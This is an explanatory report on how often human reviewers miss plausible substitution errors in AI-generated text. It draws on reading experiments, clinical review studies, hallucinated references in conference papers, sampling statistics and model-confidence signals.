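It is unclear whether a hard-to-read font makes people less likely to fall for the illusion. Song and Schwarz reported this effect in 2008, but each of their experiments used only two questions, one with an error and one without, and Speckmann notes that a 2015 replication with the same materials did not find it. If the effect is real, it is worrying for AI text, which is usually very easy to read.

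### Rare errors and false memories

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how common errors were and found that people were better at catching them when there were more. People may partly have lowered their threshold for calling a sentence wrong, since someone who has just seen several errors has good reason to doubt the next sentence.

The usual catch rates probably overstate how often reviewers notice errors in AI text. Kamas and colleagues put an error in half of their questions and told participants to expect some, as did Speckmann and Unkelbach. A reviewer of a good model's output may read many correct statements before reaching a wrong one.

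Bottoms and colleagues also found that people who had failed to notice an error were more likely to use it later when they answered general knowledge questions, even if they had known the right fact beforehand. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment from their laboratory in which people who had read a question with the wrong name gave that name in 13.8% of their answers to the later direct question. The rate was 2.7% after the correct question and 3.3% after a question with no name. For the half of the questions that fooled people most, the wrong name appeared in 21.5% of later answers, compared with about 5% otherwise.

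A reviewer who misses a substitution may therefore remember the false statement as true, at least for a while. Participants in that experiment took the later test in the same session, and Kamas and colleagues expected the effect to fade with time.

The same effect causes a problem for the experiments. Researchers usually test knowledge after the main questions and leave out every fact that a person gets wrong. Some people who knew about Noah when they arrived answer "Moses" by the end, so the researchers treat them as ignorant of the fact and discard the cases in which the illusion was strongest. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that this method probably underestimates the illusion.

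### From quiz questions to AI text

The experiment closest to reviewing a draft dates from 1987. Baker and Wagner gave people short informative paragraphs and asked them to underline anything false. They had, for example, replaced leeches with rats in a sentence about bloodletting. Büttner's table gives these catch rates for facts that the readers knew:

| Position of the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|
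| Main clause | 80% |
| Subordinate clause | 69% |
| First of two clauses joined by "and" | 78% |
| Second of two clauses joined by "and" | 79% |

These readers' only task was to find errors, and they still missed 20 to 31% of them. They missed errors most often in subordinate clauses, where writers usually put background information. The experiment did not compare close substitutes with distant ones, so the figures are for false statements in general.

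Readers are more likely to miss a wrong name in AI text when it is a passing detail than when it is the answer to a question. If a model's answer to who took the animals on the Ark is "Moses", a reader who knows the story will probably object. Participants answered that same question correctly in the knowledge tests. The illusion is more of a danger when Moses appears in passing, such as in an explanation of how long the flood lasted. Reports, summaries and biographies contain many such names, and a reviewer who concentrates on the main claims will give them the least attention.

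The exact laboratory rates are unlikely to carry over to AI output. Büttner found that questions produce more illusions than statements, and AI output consists mostly of statements. She also had people rate typical test sentences and sentences from real texts, and the ratings differed on several scales. Reviewers can take more than five seconds over a sentence, and they can look things up, which participants could not. These differences should all make errors in AI text easier to catch than errors in quiz questions, but their rarity should make them harder to catch.

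The largest difference between these experiments and reviewing AI text is what readers know. In most of the experiments, a miss counted only if the person knew the right answer, so the rates describe readers who had the knowledge to catch the error. Reviewers of AI text also meet names, dates and codes they have never learned. They then remember nothing that could contradict a plausible neighbour, and however careful or suspicious they are, they can't tell which is right without looking it up.

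## How often do professional reviewers catch such errors?

The share of errors that professional reviewers catch varies widely between settings. In one simulation, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. When transcriptionists checked dictated hospital notes against a recording, they removed about nine in ten of the serious errors. Reviewers seem to do much better when they have something to compare the text with. But these studies mostly count all errors together, so they give no separate catch rate for substitutions.

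### Doctors reviewing messages to patients

Some health systems now use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send through a secure website, the patient portal. A doctor reviews each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues simulated this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the results. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained a serious error. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

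Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors:

| Error in the draft | Is it a substitution? |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a drug | Only if the result is the name of another drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Partly, because the advice was real but no longer current |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | No, this is an omission |
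| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The closest of the four |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain. A stomach bug is a plausible neighbour in the sense that it is a real, far more common illness with many of the same symptoms. But to catch the error, the doctors had to recognise an emergency from the description of the child's symptoms, which is a different task from noticing a wrong name. The draft also failed to give a warning, and Medical Economics calls the error an omission.

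Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed this error. The overall average implies that, on average, about 13 missed each of the other three. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect how hard that particular case was, since there was only one error of each kind.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has checked the facts.

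Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted them. If serious errors are rarer in practice, doctors may miss an even larger share of them, as readers did in Bottoms and colleagues' experiments. But no real patient depended on these replies, so the doctors may have taken less care than they do at work.

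### Dictated notes checked against a recording

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), shows that doctors were responsible for only a small part of that improvement.

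Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through matters such as billing.

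Of the notes the software produced, 63.6% contained at least one such error. That share fell to 14.7% after the transcriptionists corrected the notes and to 7.8% after the doctors reviewed them. The table counts individual errors instead of notes. Its rows overlap because the researchers classified each error both by how the words had changed and by what they were about.

| Type of error | From the software | After transcriptionists | After doctors | Transcriptionists removed | Doctors removed |
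|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |
| Nonsensical wrong words | 574 | 31 | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| Wrong words due to unclear speech | 1,489 | 99 | 58 | 93% | 41% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| In the name or dose of a drug | 186 | 15 | 6 | 92% | 60% |
| In a diagnosis | 175 | 21 | 18 | 88% | 14% |

The transcriptionists removed about the same share of every type of error. They could check each word against the recording, which is an identity check in the terms used for AI output. A plausible wrong word is not much harder to find that way than an absurd one.

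The doctors' results varied much more. They fixed 61% of the remaining nonsense, 41% of the words that the software had misheard because of unclear speech, and 24% of the missing words. We would expect this if the doctors mostly checked whether the notes made sense. O'Kane and colleagues also suggest that omissions are particularly hard to spot because a reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. If so, omissions may be harder to catch than substitutions.

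The comparison between error types is rough. The doctors saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were probably harder to spot than average, and some types had few errors. A doctor who rewrote a sentence may also have removed an error without noticing it. The low figure for diagnoses is based on only 21 errors, many of which may have been trivial.

Sometimes the software replaced the right term with a real one that sounded similar. When one doctor dictated "Rapamune 4 mg", the software wrote "Verapamil 4 mg". Rapamune helps prevent the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, while verapamil treats high blood pressure and some heart conditions. Someone who did not know the patient would have little reason to doubt the wrong drug. Other errors were obvious, as when the software transcribed "lamotrigine therapy" as "layman will try therapy". Zhou and colleagues do not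 count errors like the verapamil one separately, so their figures cannot show how often the doctors caught them.

Some doctors seem to have barely read their notes. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Half the doctors also signed more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist had returned the note, by which time they may have forgotten some details.

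Two annotators whose only task was to find errors independently marked the errors in 33 versions of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words. The signed notes therefore probably contained somewhat more errors than the study counted.

These results may not carry over to language models. The dictation software produced a lot of obvious nonsense, which is easy to notice and correct. A language model usually writes fluent text, so a larger share of its errors will be plausible. In addition, many doctors review AI drafts without a transcriptionist's help.

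### AI drafts of hospital notes

In a study at a hospital in Seoul, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases without AI help, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*). The researchers then searched the 50 drafts for false statements and found one, which said that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had not. Five doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

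The splint and dressing did not take the place of another treatment, so this error was not a substitution. The result is also weak evidence of catch rates in general. Even if we treat the six doctors as a random sample, five catches out of six are compatible with a true rate for this one error anywhere between about 36% and nearly 100%. The doctors also knew the cases unusually well because they had just written about the same patients themselves, whereas in ordinary use the draft would replace that writing.

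Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate overall. Three other emergency doctors rated the notes for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The unedited AI drafts averaged 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38, and the notes that the doctors had written without AI 4.20. The raters often disagreed about correctness, so the small difference between the edited and unedited drafts may not mean much.

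*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of 200 real notes from a medical centre in California with the final versions. The AI systems had written the drafts from conversations between clinicians and patients. Of 713 edited passages, 27.3% involved a change to medication, 25.9% a change to a diagnosis and 8.8% a change to a name or another personal detail. The study doesn't show which errors clinicians missed.

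Clinicians evidently change the kinds of details that substitutions affect, but many of their edits added information instead of correcting an error, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Guo and colleagues also selected only notes that clinicians had edited, and they compared the drafts with the final notes, not with the conversations. An error that a clinician overlooked would appear in both versions, so this method cannot show what share of errors clinicians catch.

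### False references in accepted papers

Peer review provides more evidence. Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, several researchers in the field review it. Others can later check whether the works it cites exist and who wrote them, which is easier than reconstructing what happened to a patient.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked the final versions of papers accepted at three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, ignoring smaller mistakes such as a wrong year. Usually fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated. But papers have many references, and about 5% of the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two that were probably hallucinated. Some award-winning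 papers had them too.

Citing a real paper with the wrong authors is closer to substitution than citing a paper that does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, gives an example in which the title and conference were real but all four authors were wrong. The page number was also wrong, because no paper in that volume starts on that page. The rates in *Phantom References* combine such cases with nonexistent works, so they are not rates of substitution.

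GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, found a lower rate. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 false references in 53 of the 4,841 papers they scanned (1.1%). They left out mistakes that a human author could plausibly have made. They write that they found hundreds of false references but list only 100 that a person had confirmed. The true share of affected papers may therefore be higher than 1.1%.

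Other counts suggest the problem grew quickly in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found references to nonexistent works in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. According to Tay, a data specialist at Singapore Management University's library, 1.07% of these papers had invalid or fabricated references, with a rise of 80.9% in 2025. In the same study's survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking them. Many false references therefore reach reviewers without the author having checked them.

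These figures show how common errors are after review, not what share of them reviewers catch. To calculate that catch rate, we would also need to know how many false references the reviewers found. ACL (2026), the organisation behind a major conference on language technology, reports that reviewers identified many nonexistent references, which led it to reject those submissions. It then checked the papers it had accepted and found more than 100 that still cited nonexistent works. "Many" is too vague for us to calculate a catch rate. If reviewers had caught 100 such papers and missed 100, the rate would be 50%, but if they had caught only 20, it would be 17%.

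Reviewers may also never have seen some of these references, because authors can revise a paper after review and these studies checked the published or final versions. GPTZero's earlier search avoided this problem by checking papers still under review for ICLR 2026, where it found 50 false references.

### Which kinds of false reference get through?

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault:

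| Fault | References |
|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 |
| A real identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 |
| Placeholder text that nobody had filled in | 2 |
| A plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

Only the 27 mixed references and the four with another paper's identifier resemble substitutions, and most of these also contain something false. One of the closest cases combines two real papers. It gives the title of a paper on DeepFM, a method for predicting which links people will click, but lists the authors, year and conference from Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's paper on Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. Many reviewers at an AI conference would recognise these names, which might make the reference look more trustworthy. A language model could have chosen the better-known authors, or someone writing the paper could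 have accidentally merged two entries in a reference list.

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Ansari sorted all 100 references alone, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. He also gave each reference a secondary fault. Another paper's identifier was the main fault in 4 references and the secondary fault in 29 more, so the total is 4 or 33, depending on whether secondary faults are counted. By his definition, a wholly invented reference has an invented identifier, but he describes some references as wholly invented even though their identifiers lead to real papers.

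One such reference named Mehdi Azabou as first author of a paper on "Mineclip". After GPTZero published its list, the researchers who had used this reference said they had meant to cite *Mine Your Own View*, a real paper by Azabou and others. Ansari classifies the reference as wholly invented, but it had the right first author and a title with a similar beginning. An invented reference is hard to tell from a badly distorted real one without knowing which work the author meant to cite.

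Ansari argues that false references get through because they pass several quick checks at once, such as whether the title suits the subject, the names are familiar or the link leads to a real paper. This may be true of some, but others on the list should have failed any check. Two name the author as "Firstname Lastname", another names "John Doe and Jane Smith", and several have identifiers that end in "XXXX". If reviewers missed these, they probably weren't reading the reference lists closely, so we cannot conclude that they missed the other references because those were plausible.

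The list also contains only references that got through review, so the mix of types on it does not show which type is hardest to catch. Ansari counted 66 invented references and 31 that resembled substitutions. Those counts would result if reviewers had caught none of either type, but also if the submitted papers had contained 132 invented references and reviewers had caught half of those and none that resembled substitutions.

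The most important gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how many references reviewers miss when a model cites the wrong paper but gets all of that paper's details right. GPTZero's software flags a reference if it cannot find the work or if the details match only in part, so it would not flag these. Ansari acknowledges that references which look correct but misrepresent their source would escape this check. The definition in *Phantom References* also excludes them, because the cited work exists and has the right authors.

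### Did NeurIPS expect reviewers to check references?

It is unclear how far NeurIPS expected its reviewers to check references. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the conference board's statement to *Fortune* about GPTZero's findings. The board said "in 2025, reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations". It also said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

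But NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* do not mention hallucinations or ask reviewers to check the references. They ask for scores on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and they warn that links in a paper may be unsafe or may record who visits them. The conference may have given the instruction elsewhere, such as in an email.

In a separate policy on language models, NeurIPS (2025) makes authors responsible for their references and says it may withdraw a published paper if its authors did not check references generated by a model. The policy also forbids reviewers to share a submission with a language model. Reviewers could still look up references one by one, but the conference received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and gave reviewers about five weeks to write their reviews.

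The false references at NeurIPS therefore show that peer review did not work as a check on references, but not how many errors reviewers would miss if they were clearly asked to check references and given time to do it. The test with patient messages is more informative on this point, because reviewing the drafts was the doctors' whole task.

### Are substitutions harder to catch than other errors?

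None of these studies separates substitutions from other errors, so they cannot show whether professional reviewers miss substitutions more often. The most direct evidence still comes from the reading experiments, in which people missed close names about twice as often as distant ones, but those readers were not professional reviewers.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people judge plausible errors by having evaluators assess answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how an answer looked and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. This fits the idea that fluent writing hides errors, but each round changed both the tasks and the assessment forms, so it is hard to say why their judgements changed. Well-written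 wrong answers also include many errors that are not substitutions.

To compare the two kinds of error, researchers would need a much larger study than Biro and colleagues'. Suppose that doctors catch 50% of inventions and 35% of substitutions. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews needed for each kind of error is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.65)}{(0.5 - 0.35)^2} \approx 166$$

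Biro and colleagues had 20 reviews of each error. One doctor could review several drafts, but the total number of reviews would then have to be higher, because a careful doctor will tend to catch errors of both kinds.

The two kinds of error should also be tested in otherwise identical sentences. If a patient takes hydroxyzine, for example, one group of doctors could see a draft that says hydralazine, a real drug with a similar name, while a second group sees a made-up name and a third sees the correct one. The third group would show how often doctors object to a correct name. Giving half of each group the patient's medication list would test whether doctors catch substitutions as reliably as made-up names when they have a source to check against.

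## What can a spot-check of a sample show?

A spot-check can show how common the errors noticed by a reviewer are. To estimate how common errors are overall, we also need to know the share of errors the reviewer catches, which is usually unknown.

Let $p$ be the error prevalence and $d$ the reviewer's catch rate. For a randomly chosen output, the chance that it is wrong and that the reviewer notices is $pd$. The chance that the reviewer finds nothing in $n$ outputs is $(1-pd)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one error is

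$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer reads 50 outputs. A reviewer who catches every error has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors, slightly less than the share caught by doctors who checked AI-drafted messages, has a 26% chance. These figures assume that the sample is drawn at random from a much larger set, and that the reviewer looks up anything suspicious and so raises no false alarms.

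Inspectors who look for pests in shipments of fruit and plants use the same formula. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for plant health, calls $d$ the "efficacy" of detection and advises against assuming that it is 100%. The standard lists how many units must pass inspection to rule out, with 95% confidence, that 1% or more are infested:

| Catch rate | Units that must all pass |
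|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 25% | 1,197 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

If a reviewer reads 300 outputs and finds no errors, we can therefore be 95% confident only that $pd$ is below about 1%. If the reviewer's catch rate is 30%, $p$ is then below about 3.3%. The limit can differ between types of error. If the same reviewer caught 90% of typing errors but 10% of substitutions, the upper limit would be about 1.1% of outputs for typing errors and about 10% for substitutions.

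The number of outputs checked matters more than their share of the total. The IPPC gives the example of inspectors who always check 2% of a shipment. If 10% of the units are infested, they have a 19% chance of finding a pest in a shipment of 100 units, where they check 2, and an 88% chance in a shipment of 1,000, where they check 20.

A larger sample doesn't help with errors that the reviewer can't recognise. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard for auditors of American companies, separates the risk of an unrepresentative sample from other risks, such as the risk that an auditor "may fail to recognize misstatements included in documents that he examines". That risk remains even if the auditor examines every document.

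How much a clean sample can rule out depends almost entirely on $n$ times $d$, the number of outputs checked times the share of errors the reviewer catches. Reading 300 outputs with a catch rate of 30% therefore rules out about as much as looking up every fact in 90. At that catch rate, looking up the facts in fewer outputs is often a better use of time than reading more, unless looking up an output takes more than about three times as long as reading it.

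### Errors among rare items

A random sample provides little evidence about rare items because it contains few of them. Suppose that 5% of outputs concern rare items and that 20% of these are wrong, compared with 0.1% of the other outputs. The numbers are illustrative, but models do make more errors about obscure subjects.

| Sample of 100 outputs | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance that a perfect reviewer finds none | Chance that a reviewer who catches 30% finds none |
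|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 33% | 72% |
| Rare items only | 20 | almost 0% | 0.2% |

The random sample accurately reflects the overall prevalence of about 1.1%. But more than 90% of the errors are in 5% of the outputs, and the overall figure would badly mislead anyone who mostly asks about rare items.

The usual solution is to divide the outputs into groups and sample from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. IPPC says this almost always improves accuracy, and PCAOB notes it can reduce the number of items an auditor has to check. A reviewer could group outputs by their subjects' Wikipedia page views, check 100 from each group, and weight the results by group size. Checking only the rare items is a good way to find errors, but the resulting error rate doesn't apply to the other outputs.

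The common items still need checking because some mix-ups involve well-known people, such as Ashley MacIsaac.

Reviewers also tend to know less about rare items, so their catch rate is probably lowest where errors are most common. If they caught only 10% of the 20 errors among rare items, they would notice 2. They should look rare items up.

Errors can also cluster within documents. Suppose 2% of the facts in a set of biographies are wrong, but all the errors are in one tenth of the biographies, where 20% of the facts are wrong. A perfect reviewer who checks 300 facts from 300 different biographies will almost certainly find an error. If the 300 facts come from ten biographies, there is a 35% chance that all ten are free of errors. IPPC considers this effect small in most shipments, but a model with little information about a person may get many facts about them wrong.

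### Do reviewers miss more when errors are rare?

The catch rate is fixed in the formula, but people who search images miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It matters for airport security officers, who look for weapons in X-ray images that almost never contain one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more just by making targets rarer.

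Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 1 to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's response criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity did not reliably change.

The effect has held up in many experiments. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the effect's average size may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, which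 may be closer to the error rate of a good model on easy questions.

It is less clear how strongly the effect applies to people who review AI text. Bottoms and colleagues found that readers caught fewer wrong names when errors were rarer, which is consistent with the effect. But Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right, and reviewers rarely get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, and the effect appeared only with feedback. That task is more like an identity check than searching a suitcase for a knife is.

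In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the images. This explanation may be compatible with a higher criterion, because someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking misses targets but also raises fewer false alarms, which looks partly like greater caution about reporting a target.

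The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one team tested, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one remedy helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also led to more false alarms. It added short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback.

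If the catch rate does fall with prevalence, spot-checks will exaggerate how much a model has improved. Suppose a new model reduces the error prevalence from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 30% because errors are rarer. The reviewer then finds errors in 0.6% of outputs instead of 5%, so the new model seems to make about one-eighth as many errors as the old one, when it actually makes one-fifth as many.

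### Planting errors to test the reviewer

One way to measure the catch rate is to plant known errors in the outputs and count how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%. If the reviewer also finds 7 real errors, the estimated number of real errors is 7/0.7 = 10.

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the model's own errors and finds 7, there are probably about 23, not 10. This could easily happen if the planted errors were invented names and the model's own errors were plausible neighbours.

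Airports have long used a similar method. Their software adds X-ray images of weapons and other prohibited items to images of passengers' bags, then records whether the security officer reports them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

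Officers found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting an officer who finds 90% of the projected items to find 90% of real threats. Projected items may be easier to find partly because some look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this problem with security officers. Officers may also recognise images that they have seen before.

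The projected items were still useful for comparing officers, because officers who found more of them also tended to do better in the covert tests. Similarly, planted errors could show which of two reviewers is better, even if they overstate both reviewers' catch rates.

A precise estimate of the catch rate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer finds 6 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If the reviewer then finds no errors in a sample of 300, the upper limit on error prevalence is between 1.8% and 8.4%, depending on the true catch rate. With 30 of 100 found, the range for the catch rate narrows to 21–40%, and the range for the upper limit to 2.5–4.7%. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough ranking of officers took about 100 tests per officer.

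The most realistic errors to plant are probably mistakes the same model has already made and someone has found by looking up the facts. Even these could make a reviewer more alert, because planting them makes errors more common. Airports want the extra alertness, but it may make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in ordinary reviews, where no errors are planted.

### Comparing two reviewers

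Another method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same outputs separately and then compare their lists. Suppose that one finds $a$ errors, the other finds $b$, and $c$ errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found $c$ of the first reviewer's $a$ errors, which suggests a catch rate of $c/a$. If that rate applies to all errors, the total number is

$$N \approx \frac{b}{c/a} = \frac{ab}{c}$$

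For example, if one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 of those are found by both, the estimate is 50 errors in total. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) attributes this solution to the mathematician George Pólya, but Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the estimate to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekar. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones appear in a later catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that only the totals matter, so reviewers can add up their results over many outputs.

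The estimate can be far too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a set of outputs contains 40 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 60 subtle ones, which each reviewer catches 10% of the time. The table shows averages for this example.

| Type of error | Number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 36 | 32.4 |
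| Subtle | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 33 |

The formula gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53 errors. The reviewers have found 51 different errors, so they would conclude that only about two are left, but 49 remain, nearly all of them subtle. The estimate is too low because most of the errors on the first reviewer's list are obvious, so the second reviewer found 79% of the errors on that list but only 42% of all errors.

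If neither reviewer could recognise any of the subtle errors, the formula would give a total of 40 errors, and the reviewers would have no sign that another 60 existed.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested this problem in simulated software inspections. Each program had 30 defects, each either easy or very hard to find. When both inspectors were skilled and all the defects were easy, the typical estimate of the total was only 3% too low. It was 30% too low when a third of the defects were hard and 57% too low when two thirds were.

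Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method also gives estimates that are too low in real inspections, because these don't fully meet its assumptions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. But with only two inspectors, that version did little better in El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, where its typical estimates were 23% and 53% too low in the same two cases.

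El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect a program again. For example, if the inspectors have clearly found most of the defects, it may not matter if the estimate is 20% too low. In the illustration above, however, the decision would probably be wrong, because the reviewers would think they had found about 95% of the errors when they had found 51%.

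The formula does work with errors of unequal difficulty if one of the reviewers catches all types equally often. Suppose the first reviewer reads the outputs as before and finds 42 errors, while the second looks up every fact and catches 90% of both types. On average, the second reviewer finds 90 errors, including 37.8 of the first reviewer's 42, so the estimate is 42 × 90 / 37.8 = 100. The estimate would still be 100 if the second reviewer caught only half of each type.

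Zhou and colleagues' transcriptionists came close to this, removing about the same share of every type of error. Looking up every fact takes longer than reading, so the second reviewer could do it for only a random part of the sample and compare the two lists for those outputs.

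## Can the model's own confidence reveal the error?

A model's confidence can reveal some substitution errors, but it is least reliable when the model has learned a strong link between the question and the wrong item. In the most direct test, answer probability separated right answers quite well from wrong answers that drew little on what the model had learned about the person in the question. It did no better than chance when the wrong answers drew heavily on that knowledge.

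### Three signals

The simplest signal is the probability of the answer, which the model computes anyway, although many companies do not show it to users.

Another signal is agreement between repeated answers, which a researcher collects while letting the model choose its tokens partly at random.

Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading and answering. They collect the hidden states for many answers already marked right or wrong, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. Outsiders can do this only with open models.

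Most of the studies below score a signal by its AUROC, the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two answers are the same, since "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, a simple version of the measure is

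$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the full version also uses the probability of each answer. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Barack Obama was born.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Honolulu ten times | 0 |
| Honolulu nine times, Chicago once | 0.33 |
| Chicago nine times, Honolulu once | 0.33 |
| Honolulu five times, Chicago five times | 0.69 |
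| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

In the third row, the sum is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. The second row gives the same result because the formula does not take into account which answer is correct. The formula can therefore suggest that a model is guessing when it names ten different cities, but it cannot distinguish a consistent substitution from knowledge.

Small samples make this worse. If a model names Chicago 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five sampled answers will all name Chicago, giving an entropy of 0.

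### Wrong answers with and without a strong association

Cheang and colleagues tested all three signals on two groups of wrong answers. They asked two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 questions, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

Cheang and colleagues then measured how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name. Models pass information from earlier words to later ones through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention to the name and recorded how much the probabilities of the next token changed. An error counted as associated if blocking attention changed the probabilities more than it did for the average right answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

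The table shows how well each signal separated Llama's errors from its right answers.

| Signal | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person in the question | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
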